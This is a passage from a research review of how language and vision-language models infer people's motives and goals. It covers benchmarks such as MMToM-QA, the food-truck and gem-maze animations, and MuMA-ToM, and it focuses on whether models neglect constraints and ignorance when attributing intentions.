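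Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar pattern in four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1. They then used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 12B, whose internal activity outsiders can inspect, to examine whether a model detects malice but does not mention it.

They used a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal activity that researchers tune to predict some property of the text. They trained one probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that state different motives. They took the probe's reading just before Gemma gave its rating, and put both on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing motive. The table gives the results for a doctor who reports the fraud inside the hospital.

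| Motive | Probe reading | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma's ratings for duty and helping were well above the probe's readings. The differences for self-interest and the wish to harm were within the margin of error. Gemma's ratings therefore seem to show more virtue than its internal representations do, but they show little malice mainly because the representations contain little. The probe's reading for harm was slightly higher than the rating, so a small amount of concealment is possible.

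A probe picks up only information that lies along one direction in the network's activity, so Gemma may still have other information about malice when the reading is near zero. A probe may also pick up information that the network doesn't use. Wu and Shi tested whether Gemma uses the harm direction by adding activity along it, which raised Gemma's ratings of harm to the human level. It raised the ratings of self-interest almost as much, so the direction affects the answers but isn't specific to one motive. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same test on the Claude models.

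Gemma could attribute malice when the story gave a reason for it. A parallel story was about an insurance employee, and 201 people explained his behaviour in their own words. Depending on the version, 8.5% to 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. When they added an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, it was 7% or less.

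In the story about the doctor, a similar sentence about resentment also lowered the readings for duty and helping by 0.20 to 0.40 on the probe scale. This resembles explaining away, but the sentence might have lowered these readings just by showing the doctor in a bad light. Resentment is also a cause within the doctor, so the result doesn't show how Gemma would treat a cause in his circumstances.

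### Whether charity is a form of constraint neglect

A model that sees good motives everywhere can still be making the fundamental attribution error, because duty and kindness are facts about a person just as much as malice is. If a rule obliged every doctor to report fraud and the hospital dismissed anyone who kept quiet, an observer who praised Dr Bauer's sense of duty would be overlooking a constraint. None of the 12 statements mentions a constraint of this kind, so respondents can disagree with all of them but can't say that he had to do it.

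Charity also affects what an observer believes before the doctor acts. Suppose that, when free to choose, a dutiful doctor reports fraud with probability 0.9 and a doctor with no sense of duty does so with probability 0.1. Under the rule, both report it equally often. Of the three observers in the table, the charitable one starts out 80% sure that a doctor is dutiful, and the other two start at 50%.

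| Observer | Belief that he is dutiful, free to choose | Belief that he is dutiful, under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, allows for the rule | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Charitable, allows for the rule | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Neutral, neglects the rule | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the rule, the charitable observer and the neglectful one both give high ratings, although only the neglectful one has made a mistake. They differ in how far their ratings fall when the rule applies. A high virtue rating alone is therefore not evidence for or against constraint neglect.

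With bad behaviour, charity can make a model look better than it is. A charitable model will ask the irritable candidate what is wrong because it thinks well of people, and it will score highly on Knipper and colleagues' questionnaire even if it gives no thought to circumstances. To distinguish charity from attention to constraints, a tester would have to put pressure on people who behave well as well as on people who behave badly. A model that is merely charitable would excuse bad behaviour with or without the pressure. (Gemma's charity has limits, though. It rated a doctor who kept quiet lower than people did on every motive, including duty and helping.)

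### The essay experiment with a machine as the reader

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Jones and Harris's experiment in which a language model reads the essays. In the nearest study, the psychologists Mahzarin Banaji and Steven Lehr instead asked GPT-4o to write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), it rated his leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a positive essay than after choosing to write a negative one. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, reports that its opinions shifted more when the prompt presented the choice of essay as the model's own.

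We would expect a difference in this direction from an observer who gives more weight to free choices. But the difference is in opinions that GPT-4o expressed as its own, and a model may treat its own essays differently from a stranger's.

The study would be easy to repeat with a language model as the reader. In separate sessions, the model would read an essay the writer chose to write and one an instructor assigned, and estimate how likely each writer was to believe what they wrote. The tester would then ask the model, as Morris and Larrick asked people, how likely supporters and opponents were to write each essay. Bayes' rule would turn those estimates into the answer the model should have given. If its actual answer for the assigned essay were higher, the model would be neglecting the instruction. If the two answers matched, any remaining mistake would come from how often the model expects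 students to refuse.

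## Animated mazes with obstacles and costs

The questionnaires describe a person's circumstances in words, whereas viewers of an animation have to see that a wall is in the way and work out how it changes the route. Cognitive scientists have long used simple animations of a figure moving over a grid, and have recorded in detail how people interpret them. The same animations can test vision-language models, which take images or video frames as input as well as text.

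In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) showed three kinds of animation to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and compared the models' ratings with people's. They made the same comparison for their own system, LIRAS (Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis), which adds Bayesian inverse planning to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Trucks, terrain and locked doors

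The first display comes from Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing, and a building blocks his view of the far spot from the office. The restaurant story in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* adapts an earlier version of this display.

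In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen viewers judged that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, though it never appears in the animation. As with Bob's walk through the food court, an observer has to consider both that an option is missing and that the student didn't know it was missing.

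In the second display, an astronaut crosses coloured terrain on the way to a space station and can pick up care packages. Viewers rate how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut values each package. The constraint is the effort of crossing the terrain, which viewers have to infer from the route. *The naïve utility calculus* describes the theory behind the display, which is that people infer costs and rewards together by assuming that others weigh the two against each other.

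A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the terrain matters. Suppose a package is worth either 1 or 4 to the astronaut, with equal probability, and fetching it costs 1 over easy ground or 4 over rough ground. Suppose also that the astronaut fetches it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(cost − value)). Bayes' rule then gives these posteriors:

| Ground in the way | What the astronaut does | Posterior that the package is worth 4 |
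|---|---|---|
| Easy | Fetches the package | 0.66 |
| Easy | Leaves it | 0.09 |
| Rough | Fetches the package | 0.91 |
| Rough | Leaves it | 0.34 |

An observer who assumes all ground is easy to cross will underestimate how much the astronaut values a package that was reached by crossing rough ground. The observer will also be too sure that the astronaut doesn't care about a package left on the far side of rough ground.

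The third display is a maze with four gems, some behind locked doors. A player goes to fetch one gem and may have to collect keys on the way. Viewers see only part of the journey and rate how likely each gem is to be the goal. They have to account for the visible doors and for the rule about what a key opens, which appears only in the written instructions.

Ying and colleagues varied the rule for how keys open doors. In the basic version, a key opens one door of its own colour. In three other versions, each door needs two keys, a key works on any number of doors, or a key opens a door of a different colour. Every maze in these three versions also appears in the basic version with the same player moves, so only the rule differs. A fifth version has two players working together.

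### What the models made of trucks and terrain

The table gives each system's correlation with people's average ratings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures cover 78 food-truck and 47 astronaut animations.

| System | Trucks: what the student believed | Trucks: what he wanted | Astronaut: value of packages | Astronaut: cost of terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 (−0.13 to 0.15) | 0.23 (0.10 to 0.35) | 0.11 (−0.15 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.24 to 0.23) |
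| GPT-4o | −0.03 (−0.18 to 0.12) | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.26) | −0.20 (−0.42 to 0.05) | −0.17 (−0.36 to 0.04) |
| o3 | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.62) | 0.45 (0.35 to 0.54) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.80 (0.69 to 0.88) |
| LIRAS | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.86) | 0.75 (0.67 to 0.82) | 0.87 (0.76 to 0.94) | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.85) |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so badly that constraint neglect can't be the whole explanation. They may have misread what happened in the animations. When Ying and colleagues asked both models to describe a maze animation in which the player walks up a few squares and turns right, Gemini described one step down and one step up, and GPT-4o described the player collecting two blue keys.

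Older models had similar trouble. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, gave five models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, still images of the astronaut's route. Most of the models struggled even to count the care packages, and their ratings of costs and rewards were only weakly related to people's.

o3 judged the cost of terrain as well as LIRAS did, since their intervals overlap almost completely, but it was much worse at judging the value of packages. Its intervals were 0.69 to 0.88 for terrain and 0.12 to 0.49 for packages, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. o3 seems to recognise a constraint but then fail to use it when inferring what someone wants.

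That interpretation is plausible but goes beyond the data. Nobody told o3 how hard each terrain was to cross, so to score 0.80 it must have inferred this from the astronaut's behaviour. But this inference may be easy. An observer who sees the astronaut walk around purple ground can guess, without considering the packages, that it is hard to cross. Judging a package's value takes an extra step, because the observer has to consider both which package the astronaut took and how hard each one was to reach.

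A model could fail at this step by ignoring how hard the terrain is to cross, which would be constraint neglect. It could also ignore packages the astronaut passed over, or misread which one the astronaut picked up. Ying and colleagues report only the overall correlation, which doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Analyzing the packages beyond rough ground separately would help. If o3 neglected the terrain, it would rate them too low whether or not the astronaut fetched them.

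The same gap doesn't appear in the food truck task, where o3 was similarly mediocre at inferring the student's beliefs (0.52) and his desires (0.45), with overlapping intervals.

*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) makes it more plausible that models can see relevant details but fail to use them. It tested whether models could recognise a visual element needed to answer a harder question about a video. Six of seven models answered 70.5% to 86% of these simpler questions correctly, 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points higher than their scores on the harder ones. Failure to recognise the element therefore wasn't the main problem for any but the smallest model. However, the harder questions cover physical events and intentions in general, and few of them may involve a constraint on what someone wants.

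### How LIRAS turns a scene into a program

LIRAS first has Gemini translate the written instructions into a program in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems. The program lists the kinds of objects in the scene and what each action requires and changes. For example, moving up requires that the square above isn't a wall. Gemini keeps trying until the program is valid.

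Gemini then writes a description of the agent (the student, astronaut or player). It covers the agent's possible goals, what they can see, how hard each kind of ground might be to cross, and how reliably they pick the best action. For the food trucks, Gemini has to include the fact that buildings block the student's view.

Next, LIRAS cuts every frame into grid squares and asks Gemini what is in each square. Ying and colleagues found this necessary because the models couldn't reliably read a whole scene. Ordinary code then compares successive frames to determine which action the agent took.

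The last step uses an inference engine called SIAM (Sequential Inverse Agent Modeling) and no language model. SIAM lists every combination of goals, rewards, costs and starting beliefs that the description allows. For each combination, it calculates the value of each possible action as the reward for reaching the goal minus the cost of the shortest path there. It then uses Luce's rule to turn these values into a probability for each action.

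When the agent doesn't know where something is, the engine averages the values over the locations the agent considers possible. It multiplies the probabilities of all the observed actions to get the likelihood of each combination, then applies Bayes' rule to compute the posterior.

A wall, a locked door or a stretch of rough ground affects the result by making the path to a goal longer or more costly. If the program describes the constraint correctly, the engine will take it into account. But Gemini can introduce errors in the earlier steps by writing the wrong rule or misreading a square. Ying and colleagues found some such errors, and they needed repeated checks and new attempts to get programs that ran.

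An ablation tested how much the engine contributes by removing it. Gemini still produced the program and the symbolic record of the scene, but then gave the ratings itself.

| What the observer rates | Gemini alone | LIRAS without the engine | Full LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| The student's desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Value of packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
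| Cost of terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without the engine, LIRAS did about as badly as Gemini alone. The symbolic records must have been mostly accurate, because the full system did well with records made in the same way. So Gemini evidently had the constraints in writing and still failed to infer what the student or the astronaut wanted. This is stronger evidence of a failure to use constraints than the gap in o3's scores, because it largely rules out misread animations as the cause.

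However, it applies to one small model from early 2025, and planning code is hard to reason about without running it. A person given the same files might not do well either. Giving the symbolic records to o3 would have been more informative, but Ying and colleagues didn't try this.

### A key that opens more than one door

In the maze task, o3 matched people much more closely. The last column of the table shows how well the average ratings from one half of the participants correlated with those from the other half, which gives a rough upper limit for the scores.

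| Rule for keys | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 | LIRAS without the engine | Full LIRAS | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key, one door | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Two keys for each door | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Key and door differ in colour | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
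| Two players | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

On four of the five versions, o3 did about as well as LIRAS and agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another. It could evidently account for locked doors in most mazes, including ones with a strange rule about colours. The exception was the version with reusable keys, where o3's interval was 0.34 to 0.69 and LIRAS's was 0.61 to 0.83. The size of this gap is uncertain because the intervals overlap a little and the version has only 16 mazes.

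One maze shows what the reusable-key rule changes. The player walks up a few squares and turns right. Gem B is in that direction and needs no key, while Gem A is behind two blue doors. There are blue keys close by on the left and another at the top right.

If each key opens only one door, a player who wants A needs two blue keys and should start with the near ones on the left. The same goes for C and D, which are also behind doors. Turning right therefore suggests that the player wants B. If keys are reusable, the single key at the top right will open both doors on the way to A, so turning right makes as much sense for a player who wants A as for one who wants B.

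Suppose a player turns right with probability 0.9 when that is the sensible direction for the gem they want, and 0.1 when it isn't. With all four gems equally likely at the start, the posteriors are:

| Gem | One-use keys: chance of turning right | One-use keys: posterior | Reusable keys: chance of turning right | Reusable keys: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
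| C | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

These numbers are invented, but ratings from both people and LIRAS followed the same pattern. The ratings were higher for B than for A when keys worked only once, and almost equal when keys were reusable.

With one-use keys, o3 rated A and B about equally likely to be the goal. With reusable keys, it favoured B, although reusable keys made A easier to reach and so should have raised its rating for A.

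The explanations that Ying and colleagues print for the reusable-key maze suggest what went wrong. GPT-4o wrote that a player could reach A only by going right, which should count in A's favour, but it gave B 80 points out of 100 and A 5. Another model, apparently o3, correctly described the plan for A, which was to fetch the blue key on the far right, come back and open both doors. It wrote that the player's steps fitted the start of that plan, but still gave A only 10 points and B 60, on the grounds that the plan was long and depended on a key.

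So o3's explanation gets the new rule right but mistakenly treats a distant gem as an unlikely goal. Distance could reasonably lower the gem's prior probability, since players might prefer gems that are easy to get, but it doesn't affect how well the steps so far fit a plan to reach that gem. People apparently didn't think distance mattered much here. The explanation may not show how o3 arrived at its ratings, though, because o3 doesn't reveal its reasoning and the researchers had to ask it to justify its answers.

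Ying and colleagues show this paired comparison for only one maze. The size of the rating shifts in all 48 pairs would be better evidence about constraint neglect than the correlations are.

### Walls and strength in newer animations

Nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models on the food-truck, astronaut or gem tasks, but two papers from that year use related displays.

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, created PHASE, a set of 500 animations in the style of a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers saw moving shapes as characters. In each animation, two shapes with their own goals move among walls and objects. The shapes differ in size and strength, and neither can see everything. In one animation, a green shape is too big to get past a barrier, so a red shape brings a circle around to the green shape's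 side, and they carry it on together. A viewer who doesn't notice that the green shape can't fit may not understand why the red shape went alone.

Two hundred people watched the 100 test animations. They correctly named a shape's goal 78% of the time and the relationship between the shapes (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89% of the time. The judgments of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the one inside LIRAS, correlated with people's at less than 0.6 for both goals and relationships. SIMPLE, an inverse-planning program that simulates the physics of the scene, reached correlations of 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships.

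Ying and colleagues also tested an inverse planner that ignored the physics. It too stayed below 0.6, and when the shapes were acting independently, it identified their goals only 35% of the time. Inverse planning therefore also needed an accurate model of what the shapes could physically do. Without one, a planner will predict that a shape pushes a circle even when the shape is too weak to move it.

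The comparison with Gemini is less informative about constraints because SIMPLE works from the exact path of every shape, while a vision-language model has to extract the action from video. Ying and colleagues suggest that a weak grasp of physics may partly explain Gemini's results, but they don't test whether it identified the walls and the sizes of the shapes correctly. When two shapes wanted to take the same object to different places, SIMPLE got 59% of the goals right, compared with 76% for people, and often mistook one shape's goal for a wish to obstruct the other.

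In *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a person in a grid carries one coloured block to another, going around walls, and an observer has to work out which two blocks the person wants to put together. Zhang and colleagues found that language models alone were not good enough at this, and that adding inverse planning made them more accurate but slow and computationally demanding. They then trained small vision-language models to do the inference by themselves, without telling them the person's real goal.

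During training, the model lists possible goals and gives each a probability q. A separate planner, which knows where the walls are, calculates the likelihood L of the person's moves for each goal. With a prior p for each goal, the model's reward is

R = Σ q log(L × p) − Σ q log q

The first term favours goals that explain the moves well, and the second favours spreading probability over several goals. For any given list of goals, the reward is highest when the model's probabilities equal the posterior. If a wall forces the person onto a route that suits two goals equally well, a model that gives each goal a probability of 0.5 gets a reward log 2 (about 0.69) higher than one that is certain of either. The training therefore penalises certainty about a goal when the obstacle explains the route. After training, the models answered in a single step without the planner, and were more accurate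 than the slower systems that used inverse planning while answering.

### Tests borrowed from research on infants

Ten-month-old babies expect others to avoid needless effort, and they infer how much someone values a thing from the effort that person makes to reach it. Two benchmarks from 2021 turn such findings into tests for machines.

Tianmin Shu and colleagues built AGENT, a large set of computer-generated 3D animations. Its four kinds of scenario cover preferences between goals, efficient movement, trade-offs between cost and reward, and constraints the viewer can't see. In the last kind, the viewer has to infer a constraint from the agent's behavior instead of using known constraints to infer a goal. If an agent takes a detour for no visible reason, a sensible viewer will suspect that something hidden is in the way. A viewer who thinks only about what the agent wants has no reason to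 suspect this.

The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) uses simple animations and a format based on experiments with infants. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) explains that each episode has eight short scenes showing how an agent behaves, followed by a test scene. The machine has to judge how plausible the agent's behaviour in the test scene is compared with its behaviour in a paired version of the episode.

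Two of BIB's five sets of tasks involve constraints directly. One tests whether a machine expects agents to take efficient routes. The other tests whether it expects an agent to go for an object it can reach when its preferred object is inaccessible. An observer who had learned only the agent's preference might wrongly expect it to head for the inaccessible object anyway. This task requires predicting an agent's behavior from a known preference, so a machine could pass and still mistake the agent's second choice for a new preference.

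The deep-learning models available when BIB came out did not show infant-like reasoning on it, but they were small networks trained for the task. Nobody seems to have published results for a vision-language model on BIB or AGENT. Testing one would be fairly simple, since a tester could show it both versions of an episode and ask which ending is more surprising. The tester should also ask where the agent went and what stood in its way, to check that the model followed the animation.

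## Household searches in video and text

Like the student choosing among food trucks, a person looking for something at home has an incomplete view, because they can't see into closed cupboards. *MMToM-QA* is a test built on such searches. Jin and colleagues used VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments, to make 134 videos of a person looking for everyday objects. The average video has 1,462 frames and 36 actions, so there is much more to keep track of than in a maze.

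Jin and colleagues wrote 600 questions about the videos, each with two possible answers, neither certain but one clearly more likely. Half the questions concern beliefs, such as whether someone thinks there is wine in the fridge, and half concern goals. A model can receive the video, a written description of the apartment and the person's actions, or both. The description lists what is inside the containers, including things the person hasn't seen yet, so a good observer has to keep this information separate from what the person knows.

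Jin and colleagues also gave 120 of the questions to 180 people. With both video and text, people answered 97.5% of the belief questions and 88.5% of the goal questions correctly. With text alone, the figures fell to 91.0% and 74.0%.

### Four kinds of question about goals

The goal questions come in four types, with 75 questions each. In the first type, the person is heading for the place that holds what they want. For example, James opens a fridge containing two apples, closes it and walks towards a cabinet containing a bottle of wine. He is more likely to want the wine than an apple, because he left the apples behind.

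The second type is about false beliefs. In the earlier example, Mark walks towards a cabinet that he doesn't think contains a water glass. He probably wants the other option, a cupcake, and expects to find it there.

The third type ends with the person taking nothing from a container. For example, Mary opens a cabinet that contains a bag of chips and closes it without taking anything. The choice is between the chips and a condiment bottle, and the condiment bottle is the better answer.

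The fourth type depends on where the person might go next. William shuts one cabinet and walks towards another on the right side of the room. A dish bowl is in the dishwasher, which is further along on that side. He is more likely to want the bowl than a wine glass, because he seems to be heading towards it.

Only the second type makes the answer depend on a constraint, which is Mark's mistaken belief about the cabinet. In the other types, the evidence is mainly what the person has passed over or where they are heading. No one encounters a locked door or a shelf too high to reach. Jin and colleagues list constraints among the concepts they want to add in a future version, so the current version tests constraints only indirectly, through what the person knows and has passed over.

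Even the false-belief questions are weaker evidence than they appear. The right answer is always the object that the premise doesn't mention, so a model could learn to pick that object without using any information about Mark. Jin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the text, and it got 42.7% of these questions right, or all of them when the prompt included two worked examples. GPT-4 may have learned from the examples to reason about false beliefs, but it could just as easily have learned the shortcut.

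### Leaving a container empty-handed

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type of goal question. GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that also takes images, and it received a few frames from each video.

| Type of goal question | People, video and text | GPT-4V, video and text | People, text only | GPT-4, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the right place | 90.0 | 56.0 | 85.8 | 48.0 |
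| False belief | 91.7 | 26.7 | 76.7 | 42.7 |
| Leaves a container empty-handed | 83.3 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 2.7 |
| Future actions | 88.9 | 52.0 | 68.3 | 42.7 |
| All goal questions | 88.5 | 34.7 | 74.0 | 34.0 |

On the empty-handed questions, GPT-4 chose correctly twice in 75 attempts and GPT-4V three times. The human figures are imprecise, because a proportional sample of 120 questions would include only about 15 of this type, but the gap between humans and the models is far too large for that to explain.

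Random guessing would get 37 or 38 answers right on average, and the probability of getting three or fewer right is about two in a billion billion. Reversing GPT-4's answers would give a score of 97.3%. A model can only be wrong this consistently if it detects the difference between the two answers and then draws the opposite conclusion, so GPT-4 evidently followed the story well enough to apply a rule to it, but applied the wrong one. Two much weaker models, GPT-J and LLaMA 2, scored 50.7% and 41.3%, which is close to guessing.

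Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 assumes the goal must be one of the objects inside the container that the person opens. It then fails to recognise that the person has looked inside and changed their plan. One result fits this explanation well. With video but no text, GPT-4V scored 48.0% on these questions. It no longer had a list of what was in each container, so it may have had nothing to apply the rule to. (It may also have been unable to make out much in the video.)

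Prompting did little to help. With chain of thought, GPT-4 stayed at 2.7% and GPT-4V rose only to 8.0%. Two worked examples raised GPT-4V to 14.7% but lowered GPT-4 to zero.

### A passed-over option or a constraint?

In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it. The question is whether she has been trying to get a plate or a salmon. Nothing stops her from taking the plate, so an observer who answers "plate" has ignored her choice to leave it there rather than a constraint on what she could do.

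This alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse than chance. An observer who ignored Karen leaving the plate should consider both goals equally likely, unless something else favoured the plate. GPT-4 may have associated the oven with the objects inside it, or it may have failed to account for Karen being unable to see into the oven until she opened it. If she had known about the plate, opening the oven would suggest that she wanted the plate.

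There is some evidence that GPT-4 neglected people's ignorance by treating them as if they knew what was in closed containers. In some of the belief questions, a person looking for an object is about to open a container, and the model must say whether the person thinks the object is inside. The sensible answer is always yes, because otherwise the person would have little reason to look there. GPT-4 answered 97% of these questions correctly when the object was inside, but only 12% when it wasn't.

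A calculation with invented numbers can separate the two mistakes. Suppose Karen is equally likely to want the plate or the salmon. If she doesn't know what is in the oven, she is equally likely to open it whichever one she wants. An observer who thinks she knows what is inside expects her to open it with probability 0.9 if she wants the plate and 0.1 if she wants the salmon. Once she has looked inside, she closes the oven without taking anything with probability 0.05 if she wants the plate and 0.95 if she wants the salmon.

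| Does the observer allow for Karen not knowing what was inside? | Does the observer learn from her leaving the plate? | Posterior that she wants the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.05 |
| No | Yes | 0.32 |
| Yes | No | 0.50 |
| No | No | 0.90 |

An observer who infers from the plate she left that she didn't want it will choose the salmon, even after forgetting that she couldn't see inside. Without that inference, an observer can only guess, even when allowing for her ignorance. The empty-handed questions therefore mainly test how models treat passed-over options, although neglecting her ignorance can make a bad score worse.

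A small change to the scene would test whether a model accounts for constraints. If Karen's hands were full when she opened the oven, she would have to leave the plate whether she wanted it or not, so the posterior should return to 0.50.

### The record in 2026

At least two newer models still make this mistake. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, report that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 2.7% of the empty-handed questions right when they prompted it directly, the same score as GPT-4. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, got 1.3%, or one question out of 75.

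Gemini's other results make it less likely that the empty-handed failure comes mainly from overlooking what a person doesn't know. Gemini correctly answered every question in which someone was about to open a container that lacked the object they wanted, whereas GPT-4 got 12% of them right. Gemini also got 90.7% of the false-belief goal questions right, close to the human score of 91.7%. It could evidently allow for a person's ignorance when a question was about a belief or stated one, but it still chose the object that the person had just seen and left.

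Misread video is also an unlikely cause, because the prompts that Liao and colleagues print describe the scene and the person's actions in writing.

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a record of events that a program had checked. In one scene, Karen opens a microwave and sees a bag of chips. GPT-4o noted that she had seen the chips and not taken them, but concluded that she was searching for chips, even though leaving them suggests she wanted something else. This single example shows that a model can make the mistake without losing track of the scene.

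The next table compares scores on belief and goal questions across several reports. The scores are for models without a scaffold, which answered directly or wrote out their reasoning.

| Who answered | Source | Beliefs (%) | Goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, video and text | Jin and colleagues | 97.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4V | Jin and colleagues | 55.3 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 55.7 | 32.3 |
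| GPT-4o, chain of thought | Yi and colleagues | 85.3 | 43.5 |
| Kimi K2, chain of thought | Yi and colleagues | 70.6 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, chain of thought | Yi and colleagues | 93.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Liao and colleagues | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Liao and colleagues | 98.0 | 49.7 |

The best models tested match people at inferring beliefs, but none comes close at inferring goals. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may understate what the best systems can do now.

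GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not have been guessing about goals, even though their scores are close to the 50% that guessing would give. A model that failed every empty-handed question and answered all the others correctly would score 75%. Gemini 3.5 Flash averages 75.1% on the other three types, but the empty-handed questions lower its overall score to 57.0%. If GPT-5.4 did equally badly on them, it must have answered about two-thirds of the remaining goal questions correctly.

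Models trained to reason at length have had mixed results. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested several of them on the text-only questions, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints the scores. OpenAI's o1 did best on the goal questions, with 60.2% right at medium reasoning effort. OpenAI's o3-mini got 97.1% of the belief questions right at high effort but only 44.9% of the goal questions. More effort improved o3-mini's overall score on *MMToM-QA*, but not on the other benchmarks in the study.

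DeepSeek R1 got 24.5% of the goal questions right. The empty-handed failure can't fully explain this score, because a model that missed every question affected by that failure and guessed on the rest would still score 37.5%. R1 must also have made systematic mistakes on at least one other type of goal question.

These scores come from an altered version of the test. Some simulated homes had objects in places that violated common sense, so the researchers replaced the names of objects and locations with letters. Models could then no longer reason that a salmon is unlikely to be in a cabinet. GPT-4o still scored only 39.8% on goals, so the odd placement of objects probably isn't the main reason models do badly.

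### Help that goes wrong

*MMToM-QA* has only one person in each scene. When there are two, an observer also has to work out what each thinks the other wants. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same household simulator for 225 scenes in which two people talk, act, or do both. Each scene is split between video and text, so a model needs to combine them. The 900 questions each have three possible answers and are divided equally among three topics.

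One topic is where a person believes an object is. For example, John asks Mary where the beer is, she sends him to the coffee table, and he finds it there. If Mary wanted to help, she presumably believed the beer was on the table. If she was trying to hinder him, she didn't expect it to be there and helped him by mistake.

Other questions are about whether one person is helping another, hindering them or indifferent. In one example, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, but he finds nothing there. According to the question, Jessica knew what was in the cabinet, so she was probably trying to hinder him. If she had believed the magazine was there, the same advice would have been a failed attempt to help.

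The third topic is what one person believes about the other's goal. In one example, David puts a book on a desk, and Sarah moves it to a coffee table. The best of the three answers is that she was trying to help because she thought he wanted it there. An observer who didn't consider that Sarah might have misunderstood David's goal could easily mistake her help for mischief.

These are among the few questions in household tests that bear directly on constraint neglect, because ignorance can fully explain an action that looks hostile. The scene with Jessica shows how much ignorance matters. The table uses invented numbers and leaves out indifference. It assumes that helpful people usually name the place where they think an object is, that people who want to hinder usually name the wrong place, and that the two groups are equally common.

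| Where Jessica thinks the magazine is | Chance of naming the cabinet if she is helping | Chance if she is hindering | Posterior that she is hindering |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the table | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| In the cabinet | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unknown to the observer, with even odds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Shi and colleagues avoid the situation in the last row by including the missing facts in the question or the answers. For example, a question about someone's intentions includes what that person knew. This gives each question a clear answer but makes the test easier than real life, where an observer often has to notice that someone might have been misinformed.

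Eighteen people answered 90 of the questions. The table compares their results with those of bare models. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Who answered | Source | Beliefs about objects (%) | Helping or hindering (%) | Beliefs about the other's goal (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Shi and colleagues | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o | Shi and colleagues | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
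| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Shi and colleagues | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, chain of thought | Yi and colleagues | 66.7 | 44.4 | 64.0 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Liao and colleagues | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 85.4 |

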